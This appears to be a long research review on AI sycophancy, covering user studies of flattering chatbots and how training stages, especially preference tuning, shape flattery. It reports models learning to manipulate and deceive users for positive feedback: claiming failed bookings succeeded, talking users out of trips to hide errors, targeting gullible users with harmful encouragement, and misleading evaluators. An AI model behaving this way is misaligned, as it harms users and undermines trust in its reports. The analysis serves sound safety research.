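Distrust of AI didn't remove the advantage of flattery. People who thought an AI had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points lower than people who thought a person had, and they were less inclined to come back. But they still rated sycophantic replies higher than critical ones, and the sycophantic replies shifted their views of the quarrel just as much. In training, a user who trusts all AI advice a little less will mark two competing answers down equally, so the flattering one will still score higher. That gap will shrink only if users suspect flattery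 in particular.

The size of that premium is uncertain because Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition after finding that people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Since they had asked for ambiguous conflicts, some of that criticism must have been unfair, and part of the gap may reflect people's dislike of unfair blame. Siding with the user also raised trust in the AI's integrity less when the written replies sounded like a close friend than when they sounded impersonal. This result was barely significant, but it is consistent with Sun and Wang's finding that warmth and agreement together can look insincere.

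*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) included a neutral chatbot as well as a sycophantic one. All the chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone and format. The sycophantic chatbot was told to agree with users and support their views. For the neutral one, the model wrote an answer and then revised it to remove any remaining praise or validation. Some of the experiments added a challenging chatbot that pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

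In one study, 228 people described a personal problem and said what help they would want with it. They valued emotional support and reassurance about their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from either. Another 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their strengths, but no higher for informativeness. Flattery therefore raised approval even compared with a neutral chatbot, by providing support that the first group had mainly wanted from people close to them.

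Another 500 people tried all three chatbots for three turns each. The chatbots were labeled only as Models A, B and C, with the order and labels shuffled. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. These people tended to say it had understood them best and, compared with people who chose the challenging one, that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective.

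The remaining 45.4% preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them. A developer who trained one assistant on everyone's choices would still favour flattery, because the largest share of people chose it. Flattering only the people who prefer it would earn even more approval.

### More flattery than usual

Ordinary assistants already flatter users, so the effect of approval on training also depends on how people rate an assistant that flatters more than they are used to. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, and the objective version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The soft-sycophantic version could still disagree, but gently, and the hard-sycophantic version was told to agree even when that meant getting the facts wrong.

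The researchers first tested the four versions on benchmarks. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on five-point scales. In the table, "accepts framing" is the share of ELEPHANT answers that adopted the user's assumptions, and "accuracy under pressure" is the share of factual questions the model still answered correctly after a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

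| Version | Accepts framing | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 50% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 59% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 72% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People clearly preferred the baseline to the objective version and trusted it more, by about half a point. Neither of the more sycophantic versions differed significantly from the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust, but with about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a fifth of a point.

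The hard-sycophantic version's ratings also did not suffer, even though it gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure on the benchmark. The policy discussions had no right answers, so participants had no errors to catch. Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and warmth separately, so participants may have disliked the objective version more for its colder tone than for its disagreement. If so, an honest assistant with a warmer tone might recover much of the lost approval.

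In a companion experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails, got feedback on their drafts from one of the four versions, and revised them. Those who used the objective version added an average of 14.7 words, compared with 6.7 for the soft-sycophantic version. But the quality of the final emails, as graded by an AI, did not differ significantly, so users had little visible reason to reward the more critical feedback, at least on a task this easy.

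In the decision experiment described earlier, Conlon and Schwardmann found that approval fell slightly when they made their chatbot more sycophantic. Each person made ten decisions and discussed six or seven of them with a chatbot. In about half of these chats, the chatbot was also instructed to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. The instruction raised the share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning from 62% to 77%, and made it more flattering in every kind of task. Participants didn't know which version they had.

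After each chat, participants rated the chat from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. They had reason to take this choice seriously because the researchers carried it out for a small random share of them. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. Demand for using it again, which averaged 65%, was 1.5 percentage points lower, but this difference was not significant by the usual standard. By comparison, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised usefulness ratings by 0.18 points and demand by more than 5 percentage points.

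These drops may have occurred because the more sycophantic chatbot gave less help, rather than because people noticed the extra flattery and disliked it. That chatbot also mentioned fewer of the arguments against a choice. Usefulness ratings fell about twice as much as enjoyment ratings, which fits that explanation. The cause makes no difference to a training process that rewards approval, because extra flattery of this kind lowered approval either way.

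Users can lose much more trust in a flattering assistant when it is plainly wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), some of the 100 participants used an assistant that agreed with incorrect beliefs. They chose to trust it only 58% of the time across the three parts of the task, and their stated trust had fallen by the end, while stated trust rose in the comparison group. Users can check answers like these more easily than advice about a quarrel or a business plan.

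The results are compatible if approval rises steeply between criticism and ordinary validation, then levels off and eventually falls. Cheng and colleagues found a clear gain from validation over blame, Ibrahim and colleagues over a neutral chatbot, and Naveed and Fain over an objective one. The two experiments that went beyond the usual level of sycophancy found no gain or a slight loss. Obsequiousness and compliments on top of agreement are probably in the range where approval falls. This is an interpretation, because no experiment has tested the full range on the same people, and the studies differ in their topics as well as in the amount of flattery.

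Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already validate users about as much as users like best. If so, developers seeking user approval have little reason to add open praise. They also have little reason to reduce ordinary validation, because people rated the more neutral, objective and critical chatbots lower.

To see whether sycophancy was growing in practice, the same researchers sent 60 standard opening messages, two for each kind of decision, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the added instruction. The earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but from 2024 onward the upward trend was small and not significant (p = .136).

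The researchers also found no significant trend in agreement or flattery, which they measured separately. If training had begun to replace open praise with selective evidence, flattery scores should have fallen while the share of supporting arguments rose, but the comparison shows no clear sign of this. It could easily miss such a shift, however, because it covers only a model's first reply to a standard question about a decision, and the chatbots were instructed to reply in about two sentences. About a quarter of the replies contained no recognisable argument for either side, and the researchers counted these as balanced.

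### Three weeks with the same chatbot

All the ratings discussed so far come from a single sitting, but people would presumably become wary over many conversations. The best evidence on repeated exposure is the longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which ran for three weeks with 1,364 people. The researchers randomly assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group that used none. Each person in a chatbot group had 12 conversations, four a week, of 7 to 20 turns. They chose from 16 topics about possibly unwise things they were considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do real harm.

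From the start, people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one. This feeling grew in both groups over the three weeks, but faster with the sycophantic chatbot. The other measures taken after each session, such as people's mood and their certainty about their views, stayed flat or declined slightly. Overall, people in the sycophantic group found their conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to follow the advice than people in the neutral group.

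If repeated exposure had made people wary, the sycophantic chatbot should have lost some of its lead over the neutral one. Instead, its lead widened on how understood people felt. The slight declines on other measures are weak evidence of wariness, because people can tire of a chatbot, its compliments, or filling in the same survey twelve times without becoming suspicious. Boredom and suspicion might both lead training on ratings to replace stale forms of flattery with new ones, but a user who was only bored would still take the new ones at face value.

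At the end, participants rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched how it had been instructed to behave. They could tell that the sycophantic chatbot was on their side. These ratings don't show whether they thought its support was excessive, but their approval of it suggests that most didn't mind.

Participants also rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the chatbot trailed friends and family by 0.37 points less in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This difference between the groups appeared early and lasted all three weeks. In a statistical analysis, feeling understood explained more than half of it, while feeling more certain didn't help to explain it. Participants felt less understood by their chatbot than by other people, by 0.56 points in the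 neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group.

Their satisfaction with real social contact was also slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with others. These changes are the opposite of what we would expect from increasingly wary users, who should rely less on the assistant and more on other people for honest advice. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot left participants feeling that they had discussed their problem enough, which would make them less likely to hear a second opinion from a friend.

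Prior doubts about AI seem to have given participants little protection. In the three-week experiment, people's earlier trust in AI advice did not significantly change the main effects. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants what downsides they saw in AI tools, and those who named sycophancy or flattery responded to the chatbot's advice in the same way as everyone else. These results concern the effect of the advice or people's attitudes to it, so neither shows how a worried user would have rated a particular compliment.

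### What these experiments cannot show about wariness

Three weeks may be too short for people to discover that flattery has misled them. Someone who ended a friendship with a chatbot's encouragement might regret it only months later, and might not blame the chatbot even then. The café owner would find out whether the forecast was right only after opening. Without such a disappointment, people have little reason to reconsider advice that felt supportive. Twelve conversations are also a small part of a regular user's experience, and some users of deployed assistants report learning to spot flattery.

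Participants in the three-week experiment couldn't switch to another chatbot, so they could act on any doubts only by giving lower ratings or dropping out. The 84.3% who finished all 12 sessions earned a bonus. Dropout didn't differ significantly between the three chatbots, so the sycophantic one doesn't seem to have driven people away, but the bonus may have kept some who would otherwise have left.

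These people also had nothing to compare their chatbot with. Someone who sees only supportive answers may take them for the normal standard of advice, while a side-by-side comparison can make the difference obvious. The 500 people who tried all three chatbots could compare them, but only after three turns with each. Nobody has yet combined the two designs by giving people weeks with a sycophantic assistant and then letting them choose again. A fall in the 54.6% after long exposure would be much better evidence of wariness than flat ratings.

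Participants probably also had less reason for suspicion because Ibrahim and colleagues didn't tell them that any chatbot had instructions to flatter. Real users read news reports, hear friends complain and form opinions about a company's motives. Cheng and colleagues suggest in a preprint that preferences may change once sycophancy becomes visible, as people lose trust in a confidant whose support turns out to be insincere, but they didn't test this. Chan and Sengupta's students kept some of their liking despite seeing an obvious motive, which is a reason to expect only a partial change.

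It is also uncertain how wary the participants already were. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026, long after OpenAI had publicly withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Some participants had probably learned to discount compliments from chatbots before the first session, in which case flat ratings over the three weeks would not reflect that earlier learning. Random assignment spreads these people evenly across the groups, so the comparison between chatbots is fair, but it can't show how they would have rated the chatbots two years earlier.

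Finally, the chatbots followed fixed instructions and kept no memory of earlier sessions, so the sycophantic one flattered people by the same rules in the twelfth conversation as in the first, however they had rated it. A deployed assistant can remember what a user liked, and its developer can retrain it on new ratings. The experiment therefore tested people's responses to one constant style of flattery, which should be easier to learn to recognise than a style that changes whenever users start to object.

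## How much sycophancy comes from training on approval

Wary users can change an assistant through their ratings only to the extent that training on ratings shapes its behavior. If the assistant learned to flatter mainly by imitating example answers, before anyone rated its own answers, a drop in the extra approval that flattery earns might leave most of the flattery in place. But training on ratings can also remove a habit it didn't create. The effect of wary users therefore depends on both where sycophancy comes from and how much training on preferences can change it.

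### The original case

For several years, the main evidence that training on approval causes sycophancy came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). The team, mostly at Anthropic, which develops Claude, began by showing that five assistants of the time were sycophantic. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it.

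Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen when the others were equal. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs it hadn't seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

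Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. But training can apply a small preference across a very large number of answers, as the earlier example of a 55-in-100 preference for compliments showed.

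Sharma and colleagues then selected answers with the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Raising N to 32 made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. It still did both more often than when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the preference model's input. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model more often repeated such mistakes and slanted its feedback toward what the user liked.

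The researchers also had a language model write persuasive answers that agreed with 266 common misconceptions. The preference model scored these answers above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their errors show that raters can fail to notice sycophancy, not that they enjoy it.

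Sharma and colleagues noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and that earlier training had therefore probably contributed. According to Yang and colleagues, many later papers repeated the point about human preferences without testing the earlier stages of training.

### What optimisation adds to a starting model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes sycophancy more common. In the idealised version of RLHF, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Sycophancy rises if sycophantic answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the others. When β is small, this means a higher average reward, but when β is large, a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can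 be enough.

The result also depends on the starting model. Suppose every flattering answer has a reward 0.2 above every plain one, and β is 5. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by e, or about 2.7. A model that flattered half the time would do so 73% of the time, while one that started at 95% would rise only to 98%. Preference training may therefore reward flattery even when it barely changes a model's sycophancy score.

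If users become wary and the 0.2 advantage turns into a 0.2 penalty, the same arithmetic shows that flattery would fall from 50% to 27% in the first model, but only from 95% to about 87% in the second. Removing sycophancy takes a stronger penalty or stronger optimisation when earlier training has left more of it in the model.

### Sycophancy before preference tuning

Yang and colleagues tested three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a checkpoint (a saved copy) from each training stage. They ran SycEval, ELEPHANT and the opinion benchmark by Perez and colleagues on every checkpoint. Here are OLMo 3's results on ELEPHANT, as the percentage of responses that were sycophantic, without subtracting the human rate.

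| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, social sycophancy | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy came from imitating example answers. In each of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the supervised checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned model. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

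Tülu 3 scored 84.8% on the opinion benchmark after supervised fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference tuning, so the supervised checkpoint had 92% of the later model's score. That ratio slightly understates the effect of preference tuning, because a model that ignored users' opinions would still score about 50%. The supervised checkpoint had 83% of the later model's excess over that baseline. Preference tuning supplied 7.2 of the 19.9 points that Tülu 3 gained over the base model, more than a third.

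Sycophancy can also rise when training doesn't use judgments of what people like. OLMo 3's final training stage rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, yet the model's opinion score rose by 11.7 points during that stage, compared with 2.2 points during preference tuning.

The averages also hide changes in the form of sycophancy. The next table shows how preference tuning changed the models' answers about Reddit quarrels in which readers had found the poster at fault. Yang and colleagues' overall average for ELEPHANT includes the validation column but not the other two.

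| | Validates the writer's feelings | Avoids clear guidance | Accepts the writer's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 74.0% → 87.6% | 65.8% → 83.9% | 87.7% → 70.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 55.6% → 51.1% | 67.2% → 82.8% | 92.5% → 91.0% |
| SmolLM3 | 61.4% → 51.7% | 73.0% → 69.2% | 89.0% → 90.0% |

Preference tuning made OLMo 3 more comforting and evasive, but also more likely to question the writer's account. It made Tülu 3 slightly less validating and much more evasive, roughly as one would expect from training on wary users. But no wary users took part, so such a shift is weak evidence of co-adaptation unless researchers can rule out other causes.

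### Tracing sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues tried to find which data might be responsible by examining the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They recorded activations on 450 questions from the opinion benchmark, both when the model's answer agreed with the user and when it didn't. They then took the average difference between the two to get a "sycophancy direction".

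They checked this direction by adding it to the activations while the models answered 20 new prompts. Sycophancy, graded by another model, rose from 23 to 49.5 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but hardly changed in OLMo 3. They then ran samples of the training data through each model and measured how far the activations pointed in this direction.

On average, supervised and preference examples scored about the same. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many supervised examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all supervised. Yang and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of a model's exposure to sycophantic text.

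This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the top dataset consisted of maths word problems, including one about a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows, so the direction may partly reflect named characters and cheerful wording. Counting examples also treats the two kinds of training as equivalent, although in preference tuning the model learns from the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones, so the preference data did favour this direction.

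### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Researchers disagreed for years about where sycophancy comes from. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large models agreed with users' opinions even before RLHF, and that RLHF did not increase or remove this tendency. In 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

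In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that such studies measured different behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. In another, the user objected after the model answered.

The researchers measured, in log-odds, how far the model's own answer led the suggested one and how much of that lead the claim removed. A claim that removes 2 changes the answer if the lead was 1, but not if it was 3. Later training made the models' leads two to twenty times larger, so they often kept their answers in this test even when a claim influenced them as much as before. Models can therefore change their answers less often because they are more confident, rather than because they are less deferential.

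Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to those of a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two kinds of claim, the same kind had more influence on both the base model and the finished model trained from it. This part of sycophancy comes from pretraining and has little to do with training on approval.

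Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. The finished models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2, so preference tuning can have either effect, depending on the data.

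These tests cover single-letter answers to factual questions. They don't show where open praise comes from, or silence about a café's revenue forecast.

### Preference tuning without human approval

The strongest evidence that preference tuning increases sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). OLMo 3 dropped correct answers under pressure 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference tuning. Yang and colleagues had measured a rise of only 3.3 points for the same stage on SycEval, but from a starting rate of 60.5%. SycEval's users propose a specific wrong answer and may support it with an invented citation. This probably made the supervised model give in so often that preference tuning had less room to raise the rate.

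The extra sycophancy in OLMo 3 came from preference data that people hadn't rated. For half of the main preference data, the developers treated an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged the rest. Blank and colleagues found no examples in the data of a model giving in to a user's false objection. But in their tests, the large Qwen model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo 3 picked up this tendency from the contrast between the two models' ordinary answers.

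When the researchers trained only on the pairs from the two Qwen models, OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 12% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning can therefore increase this behaviour or nearly eliminate it. Swapping the labels also trains the model toward worse answers, so it isn't a practical remedy, but it shows that sycophancy from earlier stages needn't be permanent.

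Tülu 3's preference data also came from a GPT judge, and SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's collection. The preference stages that Yang and colleagues tested therefore used little direct human approval. These stages added little sycophancy on average, but the results don't show how much a stage based on people's own choices would add.

### What people's choices reward

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined such choices directly. They used a language model to grade 41,783 interactions from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote between two models' answers on a public website. Community Alignment contains choices made by people in five countries and is meant to represent diverse values.

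The grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative minus how often it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
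| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People often preferred agreement when the user was right, and agreeing with a correct user is not a fault in an assistant. This weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery. However, a reward model trained on many examples where the user is right could still learn to score agreement highly, and then do the same when the user is wrong.

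The figure of 23.4 is the most relevant to users' wariness because Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own requests, so their votes resemble thumbs ratings more closely than the other two datasets do. They favoured agreement most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that were wrong. But some groups in this analysis may contain little more than 100 comparisons. The two answers in Chatbot Arena also usually come from different models, and Blank and colleagues found that larger, more capable models often give in to users more, so some voters may have preferred the more capable model for reasons other than its agreement.

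In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge rather than on these choices. The judge's written criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness. They had picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the models inappropriately agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasised the opposite values. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising the values sometimes led to more inappropriate agreement than emphasising their opposites, and sometimes to less. If a developer's own criteria reward agreement, users becoming more wary won't change that part of the training signal.

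### Fixed datasets and live ratings

The stage-by-stage results limit what approval can explain about models already trained, but they are weaker evidence about an assistant whose developer keeps updating it on users' ratings. The three models that Yang and colleagues studied each made a single pass through between 169,000 and 273,000 preference pairs. Nobody then released the model, collected reactions to its new behaviour and trained it again.

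Repeated updates could have a larger effect because each round can add to the last, as in the example where training multiplied the odds of flattery by 2.7. New ratings also apply to the assistant's current answers, so they can reward a form of flattery that was rare or absent in the original data. Experiments with simulated user feedback come closer to this setting, and OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of its withdrawn GPT-4o update to putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

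Live ratings can also pass on users' growing wariness, whereas another round of training on HH-RLHF would reward exactly what it rewarded before.

### Approval carried forward in example answers

Sycophancy that appears during supervised fine-tuning may still come from raters' approval. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on the choices of raters who preferred answers that complimented them. Another developer then uses that assistant's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning of a new model. The new model learns to compliment users before anyone has rated its answers, so someone testing it after each training stage would attribute the habit to supervised fine-tuning.

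Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading assistants wrote a sizeable portion of the supervised data in their study, and that those assistants had already been through preference training. As a first check, the researchers tested Reddit replies written by people, which scored lower on the sycophancy direction than either the supervised or the preference data. This fits the idea that the supervised data inherited sycophancy from the assistants that wrote it, but the gap may also reflect differences between human and model writing that are unrelated to flattery.

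Imitation passes on some traits more than others. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 to imitate the preferred answers in its preference data, without contrasting them with the rejected ones, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with preference tuning. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a student model picked up its teacher's benchmark-related behaviour even from number sequences the teacher wrote. A hidden rule that made the teacher refuse requests containing a trigger barely carried over through text, because the sampled text contained little evidence of it.

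If flattery works the same way, compliments that appear in most of an assistant's answers should pass easily to its successors. Targeting should pass less easily, because the training examples would need to include both trusting and wary users and the different answers they received. The design of *Imprinting* (2026) could help to test this. *Imprinting* trains student models on correct science and maths answers to the same questions from teacher models with different attitudes to harmful requests, and leaves out the harmful requests themselves. Repeating this with one teacher that flatters and one that doesn't would show how much sycophancy students pick up from answers that contain none.

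Inherited flattery would slow the effect of users' wariness, since new ratings would have to counteract habits that each new set of example answers brings back. Developers could replace or filter the old data, but filtering may not be enough. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the preference pairs that seemed most responsible for OLMo 3's sycophancy, but this made little difference because pairs throughout the dataset each contributed a little.

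## What models learn when they are trained on approval that can be gamed

Testing whether training on ratings makes flattery subtler would require retraining an assistant repeatedly on people's reactions to its newest answers. Doing this with real users would be expensive, and hard to justify if the assistant learned to harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users instead. It studied feedback gaming, in which a model wins positive feedback by influencing or misleading users instead of helping them. The models were small by today's standards, but the training ran over many rounds, each using reactions to the latest version.

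### Four settings with simulated users

The main starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training. In each round it talked with simulated users, and another language model estimated how each user would rate the conversation. The researchers gave the best-rated conversations a thumbs-up and the worst-rated a thumbs-down. They then used KTO, a training algorithm that learns from individually labelled answers, to make the model more likely to give answers like the thumbs-up ones and less likely to give answers like the others. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round, and the rounds continued until ratings stopped rising.

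The team chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What raised the simulated ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful the user wants to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user and leave out the harm |
| Booking | Hearing no mention of an error in the booking tool, which the user can't see | To claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
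| Advice on an action | A pleasant experience after trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Some of this is open flattery, but leaving out the harm or the risks is closer to staying silent about the café's revenue forecast. Before training, the model almost never behaved this way, except that it sometimes did so when advising on an action and often agreed with users' political views. The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed them too, with less tuning of the training process.

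KTO cannot search for a strategy, so small variations in mostly harmless answers were enough to start the change. This is good evidence for the fourth link in the loop, that ratings shape the form flattery takes.

The researchers wrote the instructions that determined the simulated users' tastes, so the experiment does not show how many real people would give such ratings. They also concede that the setting where the model gives advice on an action is unrealistic. But they argue that a small minority of real users probably do reward harmful answers in some situations, and that this may be enough for a model to learn to give them.

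### Singling out a small minority

To test this, Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, while the others preferred sound advice even when it was unwelcome. Each conversation began with background information about the user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent and made their own decisions.

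Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to advise everyone else appropriately. The effect showed little sign of fading at still smaller shares. The model also learned to target gameable users when the background information set them apart by details other than gullibility.

Runs with different shares of gameable users somewhat resemble snapshots of a public that is becoming warier. In the earlier payoff example, targeting trusting users still raised the model's payoff when they were only a fifth of all users. The simulation shows that ordinary training can find this policy when they are only 2% of users.

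The runs were separate, though, and no user moved from one group to the other. The background information also stated the difference explicitly at the start of every conversation, while a real user's requests may reveal it only gradually, if at all. But Williams and colleagues point out that feedback combined with a memory function could train a model to behave harmfully only with users with a particular profile.

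Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who judge answers to their own requests, as the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF did, are an exception because their messages can reveal something about them.

### Filtering out the lie

The researchers then tried to remove the harmful behaviours. Mixing ordinary safety data into each round did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Before training, they also had GPT-4o-mini remove the conversations it judged harmful, using a general instruction, a written list of principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they kept the harmful conversations and used them as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

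In the booking setting, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The assistant usually gets a bad rating if it admits the error. Without a filter, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. The filter caught this lie and stopped the model from learning it, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Users who give up the trip never hear about the error, and the filter usually let these conversations through.

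This result comes closest to the prediction that penalising obvious flattery will favour a subtler form. The model also sometimes used the subtler tactic when trained without a filter. The filter removed the lie's advantage, so the second-best tactic became the best available. In the payoff example, implicit flattery overtakes overt flattery in the same way, without becoming more rewarding.

In the other settings, therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, leaving only borderline cases that it classified as harmless. Training on these still produced a model that was harmful much of the time. So rewarding mild versions of a behaviour can bring back the blatant version, at least when training merely leaves out the blatant examples. If this carries over to flattery, an assistant whose users reward flattering omissions might also keep some of its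 open praise.

A filter is only a rough stand-in for a wary user. Three of the four versions removed bad conversations from the training data, whereas a wary user would rate them lower. The fourth version used them as negative examples, so it is the closest match, but it did not solve the problem either. GPT-4o-mini also applied the same instructions in every round, so it had no way to detect that many users were abandoning their trips and look for the reason.

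### Little change on standard tests

Williams and colleagues also ran the trained models through the sycophancy tests developed by Sharma and colleagues and a test for toxic language. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every simulated user had been gameable. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting had been gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data to the training improved models' test scores but did not make them much safer in therapy conversations.

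The tests missed the harmful behaviours even though these carried over to new topics within a setting, and often from one setting to another. This was probably because the test questions contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviours, such as signs that a user was gullible.

The models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning sign either. The researchers had one model from the therapy setting reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. Its reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. Training had rewarded only the answers, not the reasoning.

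### Real evaluators and harder mistakes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder for real people to spot. The evaluators had no opinions or work of their own at stake, so the models weren't flattering them. But an evaluator who approves a wrong answer because it looks right resembles a user who likes a review because they don't notice what it leaves out.

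In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on a reward model that imitated careful judgments of such arguments, and another on a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. There weren't enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest of the available tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, and the two-test reward agreed with human judgments almost as well as evaluators agreed with one another.

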